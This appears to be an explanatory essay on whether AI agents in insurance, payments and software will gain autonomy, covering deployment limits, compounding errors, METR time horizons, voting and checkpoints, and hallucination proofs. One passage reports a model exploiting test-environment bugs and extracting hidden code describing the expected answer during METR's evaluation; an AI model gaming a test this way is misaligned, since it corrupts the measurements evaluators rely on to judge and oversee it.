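# Will AI agents in critical business systems become more autonomous?

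## The question and the argument from instability

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions, such as running code or changing a record, over several steps. Companies now let agents work on payments, insurance claims, customer records and production software (the software that runs a live service). Usually an agent works for a short stretch, and then a person checks the result or approves the next action. Companies may loosen these limits as models improve. They may also keep them, either because agents never become dependable enough for such systems or because the limits serve other purposes too.

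The German insurer Allianz illustrates this restraint by using AI on insurance claims at three levels of autonomy.

At the lowest level, the AI drafts work for a person to check. In 2024 Allianz launched Insurance Copilot, a tool for car claims in Austria. According to Allianz, it collects and summarises data from the claim and the contract, compares the claim with the invoices, points out discrepancies, suggests next steps and drafts emails. It selects its own tools for each question but doesn't make payments. A claims handler verifies the information and makes the final decision.

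One level up, the AI prepares an action and a person approves it. Project Nemo, which started in Australia in July 2025, handles claims under 500 Australian dollars for food that spoiled in a power cut. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* follows an imaginary customer, Laura, who loses 250 dollars' worth of food after a storm. Seven agents process her claim. One plans the work, one watches data security, and three others check her coverage, the weather on the day and any signs of fraud. A payout agent calculates the sum, and an audit agent writes a summary for a human colleague. All this takes less than five minutes, and the claim then waits for the colleague's decision. An Allianz executive says, "By design, payout decisions are never automated."

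At the highest level, the AI acts alone. In German pet insurance, fully automated processing handled 49.7% of claims in 2025, according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. Software reads the uploaded invoice, AI models check fields such as the date and policy number against the policy data, and staff handle uncertain cases. Allianz does not call this system an agent. The American insurer Lemonade says in its annual filing for 2025 that its claims bot, AI Jim, often pays or declines claims within seconds, although in many cases a person also reviews the incident before approval.

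Allianz's pet-claims system is probably the simplest of the company's three, but it has the most autonomy, since it alone can settle a claim without human approval.

### What an agent may do and what it can do

Separating autonomy from capability resolves the oddity. Autonomy is how much an agent may do, and with what permissions, before a person must approve, correct or take over. Capability is what the agent can do, which researchers usually measure by its score on test tasks.

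Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers choose an agent's autonomy and that capability does not settle the choice for them. To show this they hold the model, its tools, its computer and the user's request fixed, and vary only the role of the user. With the user as operator, the agent suggests search terms while the user does the research. With the user as collaborator, the two divide up a plan. A consultant gives advice while the agent plans and carries out the work, an approver steps in only at consequential points, and an observer watches, with little more than an emergency stop. Nothing about the model changes from one arrangement to the next. (Feng and colleagues keep the question of which tools an agent has apart, under the name "agency". A firm that wants to limit damage restricts tools as well as unsupervised steps, so for business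 systems the broader sense of autonomy is more useful.)

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at ExxonMobil turn the distinction into a procedure. Every system gets two grades from one to five, one for capability and one for allowed autonomy. Reviewers assess capability first, and the result limits how much autonomy they may grant. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, considering the possible impact, whether someone can undo the action, and who answers for it. If the risk is too high even at the lowest level, the application goes back for redesign. In the paper's example, the company has deployed a data engineering agent at a lower level of autonomy than its capability would permit. A less capable system can also have more freedom within a narrowly defined task, which is roughly the situation of the pet-claims system.

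Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay at the lower three levels, where a person does the work, takes advice from the agent, or supervises it as it acts. They are company staff, so their expectation is some evidence of how large firms think, but it isn't evidence that the upper two levels would fail.

A critical business system is one whose failure quickly causes serious financial, legal or physical harm. Examples include payment systems, medical records and the infrastructure behind a live service. Reliability is the probability of working without failure for a stated period under stated conditions, a definition that *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) takes from a 1990 standard of the engineering body IEEE. If an agent completes 95% of its test tasks, that success rate doesn't show how long it would run in a claims department before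 its first serious mistake, or whether the claims there resemble the test.

Operational instability is variation or failure in an agent's behaviour that keeps a business process from staying within its required limits. Variation alone can cause it. Suppose two customers file identical claims for spoiled food, and the agent pays one in full and the other in part. Each decision might be defensible, but the insurer would struggle to explain the difference to an auditor. TechTarget's *AI agents need boring rules to do useful work* makes the same point about payments, claims, employee records and inventory, where a business needs the same answer under the same conditions and a record of the reasons for it. But some variation is part of what makes the tool useful for summarising customer feedback.

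### Why reliability demands grow with use

If an agent fails once in every 10,000 actions and performs 1,000 actions a day, the firm can expect one failure every ten days, which a small team can investigate and fix. At a million actions a day, the same agent produces 100 failures a day. To get back to one failure every ten days, the firm would need an agent that fails once in ten million actions, a thousand times less often.

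When losses simply add up, though, a business that can bear them at low volume can also bear them at high volume. If each action pays out 250 dollars and each failure wastes the whole sum, the firm loses 0.01% of its payments at either volume. This is a reason to expect high autonomy in small, frequent payments.

But some failures don't add up in this way, because a single one can stop a payments system or expose medical records. The firm then cares about how long it will wait for the first such failure, and doubling the volume halves the expected wait. People must also investigate failures one at a time, and 100 investigations a day need a department. The figure of 100 a day is also only an average, and a fault that many transactions share, such as a changed data format or a new model version, can cause a month's worth of failures in one afternoon.

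The reliability a firm needs from an agent depends on how many actions the agent takes and how much harm one failure does. An agent that was reliable enough in a pilot project may therefore not be reliable enough for the whole business.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for expecting firms to hold agents back runs as follows.

1. Critical business systems tolerate few failures.
2. An agent's failures grow with the number of steps it takes unsupervised.
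3. Firms cannot contain those failures cheaply by other means.
4. So firms limit the steps that agents take and the permissions that agents hold.

The argument does match the reasons firms give. Pan and colleagues found in interviews that teams running agents deliberately limit the agents' autonomy to keep production stable. In the researchers' survey, 68% of deployed agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

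The least controversial premise is that critical systems tolerate few failures, but this is truer of single actions than of whole systems. In *The autonomy dial*, Arun proposes judging each action an agent might take by how bad an error would be and how easily someone could reverse it. Grave and irreversible actions need human authorisation, while minor and reversible ones are the best candidates for an agent working alone. A single insurance claim can involve both kinds. CIOL's *OutSystems Brings Agentic AI Into Insurance Claims Processing* describes a product for car insurers in which agents take the accident report, collect statements, analyse photographs of the damage and arrange a tow truck, while human adjusters decide on coverage, liability and payment. The product can therefore be called autonomous or restrained only with respect to a particular action.

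Each unsupervised step gives an agent another chance to make a mistake, which later steps may build on, but it can also repair an earlier one, so the premise about unsupervised steps is weaker than it looks. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran models as customer-support agents in a simulated shop for computer parts. In one task, a customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the shop's database stored as "VortexLabs", without the space. Several models searched for the brand, found nothing and told the customer that the shop didn't carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspicious and searched again by product name. Whether failures accumulate over longer tasks therefore depends on how often an agent makes errors and how often it catches them, and both rates differ between models.

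The argument depends more on the premise about containment than its place in the list suggests. If a firm could easily detect and undo an agent's mistakes, it could tolerate many of them and still let the agent run. This is often possible in software. Pan and colleagues note that coding agents get quick feedback from compilers and test suites, and Zheng and colleagues count a change committed to a source-control repository as reversible, but not a command to an industrial chemical process. Insurance is more like the chemical process in that feedback comes late. One team in the interviews runs agents that help clinicians obtain an insurer's approval for treatment, and it learns of errors only through their consequences, such as financial losses or delays for patients. One would therefore expect autonomy to rise first in software, and to rise there even if the models made as many mistakes as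 before.

In the argument from instability, the expense of human review is a reason for restraint, but it also gives firms an incentive to make that restraint unnecessary. In TechRadar's *How far can AI coding agents go independently?*, a product executive at the software company Gearset imagines a team whose agents raise its output from ten changes to forty. If a person has to examine every change, the extra changes may just wait for review. The executive expects agents to get substantially more responsibility and wants automated controls to grow with them. Gearset has a commercial interest in release tools, but the reasoning is sound. The more expensive human review becomes relative to the work it checks, the more a firm gains from finding another way to contain failures.

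If all three premises are true today, it more or less follows that firms have good reason to limit agents today. Concluding that the limits will last requires another premise, that tolerance for failure, the failure rate of agents and the cost of containing failures will all stay roughly where they are. This premise is a forecast, and the first three don't support it. Better models could lower the failure rate, and better testing and rollback could make failures cheap to contain. Firms could also come to accept more failures if agents save enough money or turn out to err less than the staff they assist.

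Firms do limit their agents, as the argument implies, but this is weak evidence that instability is the reason. A law requiring a human signature would produce the same limits even if the agents were perfectly reliable.

### Three readings of the limits

One can read the present limits in three ways, and the readings differ over what it would take to remove them.

On the first view, the limit is temporary because better models or tools would remove it. Ritchie and colleagues lean towards this view. The best model in their tests, GPT-5.2 in December 2025, failed about 40% of 150 workplace tasks, and they attribute the short runs of deployed agents to real limits in capability. If they are right, we should see firms loosen their rules for the same task some time after upgrading their model, without any change in the law. Within a firm, we should see the lightest review on the tasks with the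 lowest measured failure rates. We should also see firms lift restrictions fairly quickly once a new tool makes errors easy to reverse.

A lasting technical limit, or architectural limit, would follow from how language models work and would remain as developers scaled them up. The intuition is that a language model generates its answers flexibly, while a conventional program follows fixed code, so the model may always be less predictable. If such a limit exists, failure rates in repeated tests should level off above what critical systems can tolerate, even as capability scores keep rising. Where autonomy does grow, the gains should come from software around the model, such as fixed sequences of steps and automatic checks, and swapping in a newer model should add little. Firms in lightly regulated businesses should also face the same limit as banks and insurers wherever they need the same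 reliability.

A lasting institutional limit is one that law, liability or the consequences of error would keep in place even if agents became reliable. The advisory firm Forrester gives an example that has little to do with error rates. A large company may have several definitions of "customer". A better model might infer more accurately which one a document uses, but somebody with authority in the company still has to decide which one is official for a regulated process. As Allianz explains it, its rule about payouts is also a lasting limit, because responsibility rests with a claims professional. Outside pressure may add to such rules. PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work* reports that American state regulators are piloting a tool in 12 states to assess how insurers use AI.

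If the institutional reading is correct, companies should still require human approval even when the agent does as well as the staff in tests. The same model should have different permissions in different jurisdictions or lines of business. Its limits should change when a statute, a contract or an insurer's terms change, even if the model stays the same.

Pan and colleagues come closer to this last reading than to the temporary one. They suggest that human involvement may last as a deliberate design principle and need not be a constraint to overcome. Ritchie and colleagues cite an earlier version of the same study, including its figure for short runs, as support for a capability gap. The two groups draw very different lessons from the same findings, which suggests that the findings aren't enough to show which lesson is right.

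Most everyday observations have this defect. Allianz lets software settle many pet claims in Germany but keeps a person in charge of food-spoilage payouts in Australia. The difference might be due to law, company policy, or just pet invoices being easier to check. Allianz first said that a person made every payment decision in the Australian system, and later said that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers. It may have relaxed the rule, or it may just as easily have described an unchanged process less precisely, so the new wording is not reliable evidence of a change without the company's actual rules.

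Better evidence would come from following one firm through a model upgrade, with the task and the law unchanged, and recording both the agent's failure rate and its permissions. If the failure rate falls and the firm loosens its limits, that supports the temporary reading. If the failure rate falls to the level of the staff and the limits stay, that supports the institutional reading. If the failure rate hardly changes across several upgrades, that supports the technical reading. A firm may need a year to revise its controls, so limits that are still in place three months after an upgrade show very little.

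Limits can also tighten while models improve. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports a survey in which the share of firms allowing or planning some production changes without human review fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Such a reversal is consistent with the view that limits are temporary if firms had overestimated their agents and then learned better, but many reversals in a row would not be.

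The three readings are compatible. A firm might limit a coding agent because the current model introduces bugs that the next one will not, and limit a payout agent because the firm's lawyers insist on it.

### More autonomy and a wider gap

Two people can disagree about whether a firm's agents are becoming more autonomous because one compares what the agents are allowed to do with what they were allowed before, and the other compares it with what they are able to do. For example, an agent might reliably handle ten steps while its owner allows it five. A few model generations later, it can handle 100 and the owner allows 20. Its autonomy has quadrupled, but the share of its ability that it uses has fallen from half to a fifth. Someone who expects agents to gain freedom will point to the increase from five steps to 20, while someone who expects restraint to persist will point to the 80 steps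 the owner still withholds.

The gap between the autonomy a model could handle and the autonomy it has is called deployment overhang. It can widen for years even as autonomy rises every year. The forecasts that agents will "become more autonomous" and that firms will "keep holding them back" are therefore both easy to satisfy, and both can be true. They conflict only when they make specific predictions, such as whether an insurer that now has a person approve every payout will stop doing so for claims of a given size.

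The lack of a good measure makes the disagreement worse. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) observes that the field has no standard way to classify or measure an agent's autonomy. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations that claim to measure autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. These evaluations would show autonomy rising with benchmark scores even at a firm that had not changed its agents' permissions. The volume of automated work is also a misleading measure. If Allianz sent ten times as many food-spoilage claims through Nemo, its agents would do ten times the work, but a person would still decide on every payment.

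## How errors accumulate over a long task

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single wrong step ruins the result. The agent then completes a task of n steps correctly with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes a 10-step task about 90% of the time and a 100-step task about 37% of the time. This is the simplest version of the claim that an agent is more likely to fail the more steps it takes unsupervised.

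Given this calculation, the short runs of deployed agents seem sensible. Most of the agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would give its reviewer a bad result in about one in ten runs of that length, but it would fail in nearly two out of three runs of 100 steps without review. To finish 100 steps correctly 99% of the time, it would need to get 99.99% of its steps right, which means cutting its errors from 100 in every 10,000 steps to one.

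Small improvements in accuracy per step also let an agent finish much longer tasks. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693, although it would score less than one percentage point higher on a test of single steps.

There are many ways to divide a claim or a software change into steps, so researchers measure a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, rather than by the number of steps.

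### Time horizons

The best-known measurements are the time horizons published by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. It then runs an agent six times on each task, and software marks each run as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results, on which the probability of success falls as the human time rises. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those probabilities.

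OpenAI's GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025, on the forum LessWrong) quotes METR's 80% horizon for the same model as 25 minutes. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore shortens the tasks GPT-5 can handle by more than four-fifths.

A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. METR's professionals also start each task with little context, so a job that takes them two hours might take much less time for an employee who knows the system.

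Critical business systems need a success rate of 99% or more, but METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Anyone who wants the figure has to calculate it from the 50% horizon, and the answer depends heavily on how they assume the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

### The half-life model and its retraction

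At Oxford, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest shape. He assumed a constant hazard rate, where the hazard rate is the chance that an agent fails in the next moment of a task, given that it has not failed yet. Radioactive atoms decay in this way, and an agent would likewise have a half-life, equal to its 50% horizon. If T is that horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

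S(t) = 0.5^(t/T)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. An agent's 50% horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. Its 80% horizon is about a third as long, and its 99% horizon is about a seventieth as long. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by ten.

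The constant-hazard model fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve did, with one fewer parameter. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are sequences of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The model fitted human performance less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so the model predicts a success rate of roughly 6% on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%.

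In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, a standard curve from the study of how long things last, which adds a parameter k:

S(t) = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

If k is 1, this is the half-life model. If k is above 1, the hazard rises as the task goes on, as it does for a machine that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has survived the start of a task becomes less likely to fail in the next moment. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, clustered around 0.6, and a value of about 0.37 for humans.

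An agent with a falling hazard succeeds more often than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than its 50% horizon, but less often on shorter ones, because the two curves meet at that horizon. Firms that need a 99% success rate are interested in the shorter tasks.

Ord also noted that k had changed little as models improved. Progress came from the other parameter, which stretches the whole curve and lengthens the horizon at every success rate by the same factor. If this holds, the 99% horizon, though short, would double whenever the 50% horizon does. That fits the view that limits on autonomy are temporary, although the ratio between the two horizons would stay the same.

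### From a 16-hour horizon to 99%

In May 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. From 16 hours, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes, and the Weibull model with k at 0.6 gives about 50 seconds. A person might handle a whole claim for spoiled food in 14 minutes, while 50 seconds is about enough to compare a policy number with the one on an invoice.

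Nobody can check the 99% figures directly, but one can ask how well each model predicts the 80% horizons that METR does report.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon from half-life model | 80% horizon from Weibull model (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min | 9 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min | 21 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | 5.2 h | 2.4 h |

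All three reported values lie between the two predictions. The half-life model comes closer for the oldest of the three, and the Weibull model comes closer for the other two. Since 16 hours is a lower bound, both predictions for Mythos Preview may be too low. If the true 50% horizon were about 20 hours, the Weibull prediction would be almost exactly right and the half-life prediction would be above six hours. This is still a weak test, because METR reads both horizons off one fitted curve, so the 80% figure isn't a separate observation.

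A third candidate is the log-logistic curve that METR uses, on which the odds of success fall by a fixed factor each time the task doubles in length. Ord reports that it fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the Weibull's. For a 16-hour agent, that horizon would be about 17 minutes, longer than even the half-life model gives. The multiple depends on how steep the curve is, though. A log-logistic curve through the two horizons of Mythos Preview reaches 99% at about four minutes.

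Ord slightly favours the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". If a firm knows only that its agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, it therefore can't tell whether to trust the agent with a whole claim or only a single check.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows another rough comparison, using estimates of how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. In October they completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The longer tasks take about twice as long, so the half-life model predicts a success rate of 46% squared, or 21%, for them. The Weibull model with k at 0.6 predicts 31%. In March the two rates were 23% and 13%, and for the longer tasks the half-life model predicts 5% and the Weibull model 11%. In both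 months, success fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard would imply.

Task length also leaves a lot of the variation in success rates unexplained. In the same figures, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

### Why the measured horizons are unstable

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks behind this chart. Finding the length at which an agent fails half the time requires many tasks near that length, and the longest tasks are the scarcest. The problem predates Mythos Preview, as *How to game the METR plot* points out: METR's first set of tasks had only 14 that took between one and four hours, although the horizons of the leading 2025 models fell in that range.

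Cheating also makes the horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and scored the runs with cheating.

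The human times are uncertain as well. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that METR typically has about four human attempts per task, and that for 29% of its 228 tasks it uses an expert's estimate because it lacks valid measurements. On LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how this uncertainty affects the results. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. AI wrote nearly all the code for this analysis, and its author is pseudonymous, but the result is plausible because an error that affects all tasks alike shifts every model's horizon together and leaves the trend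 unchanged. The trend is therefore more certain than the horizons themselves, but a firm deciding about the agent it has now needs to know that agent's horizon.

Nguyen and Fithian used data to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI models rises with the time it takes a human, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Several of the 99% horizons calculated above fall within this range, where a task's length is a very poor predictor of whether an agent will complete it.

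*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's evaluations. The new version adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The longer tasks should help with the ceiling. When METR gave models the open-ended task of designing new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

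### A falling hazard or a mixture of tasks

Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve drawn across many tasks cannot show what happens inside one task, which challenges the assumption behind Ord's retraction.

If half of all tasks carry a 10% chance of failure at every step and the other half a 1% chance, the average chance of failure at the first step is 5.5%. After 20 steps, the agent has failed at most of the hard tasks, so the remaining runs are mostly easy ones and the average has dropped to about 2.2%. The hazard, or chance of failure at each step, appears to fall even though it is constant within every task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proves that a log-logistic curve, unless it is unusually steep, can come from falling, constant or rising hazards within tasks, so measuring the curve more precisely can't show which.

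If tasks differ greatly in difficulty, repeated runs of the same task will tend to end the same way, and they do. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, every run had the same result. If the runs were independent, the figure would be about 60%. METR reports a similar pattern for GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeds at about a third of them, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

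Zhao uses this agreement between runs to estimate the hazard within tasks. The hazard seems to rise for the five leading models in METR's older data, as it would if errors compounded. The result is less stable in the newer data. It holds for three of the five models with enough data when Zhao compares only runs from different batches, and for none of ten when he uses only tasks with measured human times. The estimate also assumes that a long task behaves like a short one that continues. Zhao cannot confirm this with METR's data because no task appears in them at two lengths. The paper is a preprint by a single author, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics. It gives good reason to doubt that the hazard falls within a task, but weaker reason to believe that it rises.

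If the hazard really falls during a task, a reviewer should check the beginning closely and can then leave the agent alone. If it rises, the reviewer should interrupt at regular intervals. If the risk varies mainly between tasks, the firm should sort its work by type and give the agent freedom on the types it handles well. Many tasks had the same outcome in every run, which favours sorting. But six successes in six runs don't establish a 99% success rate, since an agent that succeeds only 90% of the time would get the same result more than half the time.

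### Noticing and undoing mistakes

Under the formula pⁿ, one wrong step fails the whole task. But agents can sometimes repair their errors. An agent that makes an error in 1% of its steps has a 37% chance of finishing 100 steps if it repairs none of them. If it notices and repairs four out of five, its effective error rate falls to 0.2% and its chance of finishing rises to 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made this kind of repair when it searched a second time for the graphics cards in the simulated shop.

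Mistakes can also cause further mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2026), in *The illusion of diminishing returns*, studied this with a task that tests only execution and needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them each turn to look up some of the words and add their numbers to a running total. Accuracy per step declined as the run went on, partly because models were more likely to make an error when their earlier errors were visible in the conversation. Larger models lasted longer but were still affected by their earlier errors, while models that reason at length before answering were not. The reasoning version of GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn, against 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best.

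Their experiment contradicts the assumption that steps are independent, and the result is bad for agents because one error makes further errors more likely. This weakness looked permanent when developers only made models larger, but it went away when they trained models differently. This particular limit, at least, seems to have been temporary.

### Retries, votes and checkpoints

Firms can also correct errors outside the model. The simplest method is to check each step and repeat it if the check finds an error. For the agent that gets 99% of its steps right, if the check catches every error and the second attempt is independent of the first, both attempts fail in only one step out of 10,000. The agent then finishes 100 steps 99% of the time, with no improvement in the model. If the check misses one error in five, the figure falls to about 81%, so the quality of the check soon matters more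 than the quality of the agent.

Where no such check exists, a firm can run the step several times and take the majority answer. With three independent attempts, each 99% likely to be right, the majority is wrong about three times in 10,000, and the chance of finishing 100 steps without an error is about 97%. Nobody needs to know the right answer for voting to work, but software must be able to compare the answers. It can check whether two numbers match, but two correct summaries of an accident report can differ in every sentence.

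Checkpoints, which are saved states that a process can return to, mainly reduce the work lost when an agent fails. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step of a 100-step task. If it can test its work only at the end, and starts again whenever the test fails, it will need about 273 steps on average to finish. If it can test and save its work after every ten steps, it will need about 111. This reduction depends on being able to return to the earlier state, which is often impossible once a payment has left the bank.

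All these calculations assume that errors on separate attempts are independent. Suppose half of the agent's errors come from a misunderstanding that it repeats every time, such as a wrong reading of a policy clause. Even with a perfect check, one retry then raises the chance of finishing 100 steps from 37% to only about 60%, because the agent makes the same mistake again on the retry. Voting does even worse, because the repeated wrong answer wins the vote.

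The tasks in METR's data on which every run had the same result suggest that such repeated failures are common. GPT-5 failed every run of a third of the tasks, and a few more attempts at those would probably have achieved nothing. But these figures are for whole tasks, and errors in single steps may be less likely to recur. Splitting a task into small steps can therefore help where repeating the whole task can't.

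### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took this approach to its extreme. It used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

A single model working through the puzzle goes wrong long before the end. Meyerson and colleagues instead used a separate call to a small model for each move, giving it only the current position, the previous move and the rule for finding the next one. They repeated each call until one answer led the others by three votes, and discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format because these were signs of confused reasoning. The system completed all the moves without an error.

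The mathematics explains why this is possible. If a single answer is right with probability p, and the errors are independent, the right answer gains a lead of three votes with probability of at least

p³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³)

If a model is right 99.8% of the time, the vote goes wrong less than once in 100 million moves, and the chance of finishing the whole puzzle is about 99%. Without voting, the same model would have practically no chance of finishing. Voting takes at least three calls to the model for every move, or more than three million in all.

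The result refutes the strong claim that language models can't carry out very long processes because small errors must eventually add up. But it transfers poorly to most business tasks. In the puzzle, the researchers knew in advance how to divide the work. Each move had one right answer, the position contained all the information the model needed, and a wrong answer took effect only if it won a vote. An insurance claim, by contrast, may depend on a document that nobody thought to request. If the wording of an exclusion causes an error in one call to the model, it will probably cause the same error in the others, and all the votes will agree on the wrong answer.

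Long tasks outside software also remain much harder for agents than METR's horizons might suggest. The Turkish technology site Tamindir reports in *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* on GDPx, a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis published in November 2026. It covers 11 fields, from chip design to finance, and gives agents up to eight hours per task in realistic working environments. In the finance tasks, an agent has to find what it needs among thousands of files. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the tasks, and every model scored zero in law. Safety filters lowered some of the scores, and the test leaves out insurance, so it doesn't directly measure how well an agent would handle insurance claims. Still, METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work, and it has found that agents do worse on messier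 tasks.

Some parts of business processes resemble the puzzle, such as copying the fields of an invoice into a database or matching payments to entries in a ledger. Software can compare the answers from repeated calls to the model, and the firm can hold back the result until they agree. A firm can therefore make this work more reliable by paying for extra calls to the model it already has, and could reasonably let the agent run for thousands of steps. A decision about whether a policy covers the damage can't be checked this way, so the firm has to rely on the model's judgement or a person's.

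## Arguments that language models have a permanent reliability limit

Some researchers argue that better models won't be enough to make agents dependable, because certain failures result from how language models work. They point to the limits of computation, the way models read text, and the arithmetic of the chips that models run on. If they are right about failures that matter in payments or claims, some of today's limits on autonomy are technical and will last.

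A language model only turns input text into output text, but firms deploy it as part of a larger system. The system that settles an insurance claim, for example, also includes databases, software that checks the model's output, and staff who take over difficult cases. A model that often gets long multiplications wrong has a real limit, but a system that gives it a calculator multiplies correctly. Anyone arguing for a lasting technical limit therefore has to show that it remains whatever the firm builds around the model.

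### Proofs that every model must sometimes be wrong

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) that no language model can be free of them. They replace the real world with a formal one in which every question has exactly one correct answer, and count any other output as a hallucination. They assume that a model is a computable function, meaning a computer could in principle work out its answer to any question, and that the model learns the correct answers only from examples.

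The proof uses diagonalisation, the technique Georg Cantor used in the 19th century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a list of every model of the kind that exists today, at every stage of its training, and a list of every possible question. In the proof's hypothetical world, the correct answer to the first question differs from the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question differs from the second model's answer, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each question instead differs from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions. The proof does not depend on a model's size, design or training data.

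The proof uses an odd world whose facts are chosen only to contradict the models. Its correct answers are also computable, so some program would get them all right. The proof shows that no training method produces a perfect model for every conceivable world, but an insurer only needs a model that works in the actual world. In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Bowen Xu (2025) also objects to the proof's assumptions. Real inputs and outputs have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them, and a model could in theory memorise every correct answer. A question can also have several correct answers, and "I don't know" shouldn't automatically count as a false answer.

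Xu and colleagues also accept that their general theorem doesn't apply once a model can consult databases or use tools, because it then gets information about the correct answers from outside its training examples. Their practical conclusion is that language models should not make safety-critical decisions automatically without such aids, which is a much weaker claim than the paper's title suggests.

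A system that is allowed to say "I don't know" can avoid all errors by always abstaining, so the limit on accuracy becomes a limit on how many questions it can answer without error. In *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, Imamura (2026) considers systems that may answer yes, answer no or abstain. In some formal theories of mathematics, no program can answer yes to every provable statement and no to every refutable one. A program that never errs in such a theory must therefore abstain on some questions that have an answer.

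This result covers any computable system, so adding software checks or a second model wouldn't help. But it applies only to subjects in which no general method can find all the answers. Imamura points out that a general method does exist for arithmetic with addition alone, and one certainly exists for comparing the policy number on an invoice with the one in a database.

Requiring consistency creates a similar trade-off. As *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) recounts, Bastounis and colleagues proved in 2024 that a system that always gives an answer and reasons consistently across rewordings of a question will hallucinate infinitely often on certain problems, including some in basic arithmetic. The theorem doesn't apply directly to current models, because nobody has shown that they are this consistent.

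### Models that guess

On a rival account, hallucinations result from how developers train and score models, which developers could change. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by OpenAI employees, offers a counterexample to the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A system with a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers could answer whatever these cover and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would have little commercial value.

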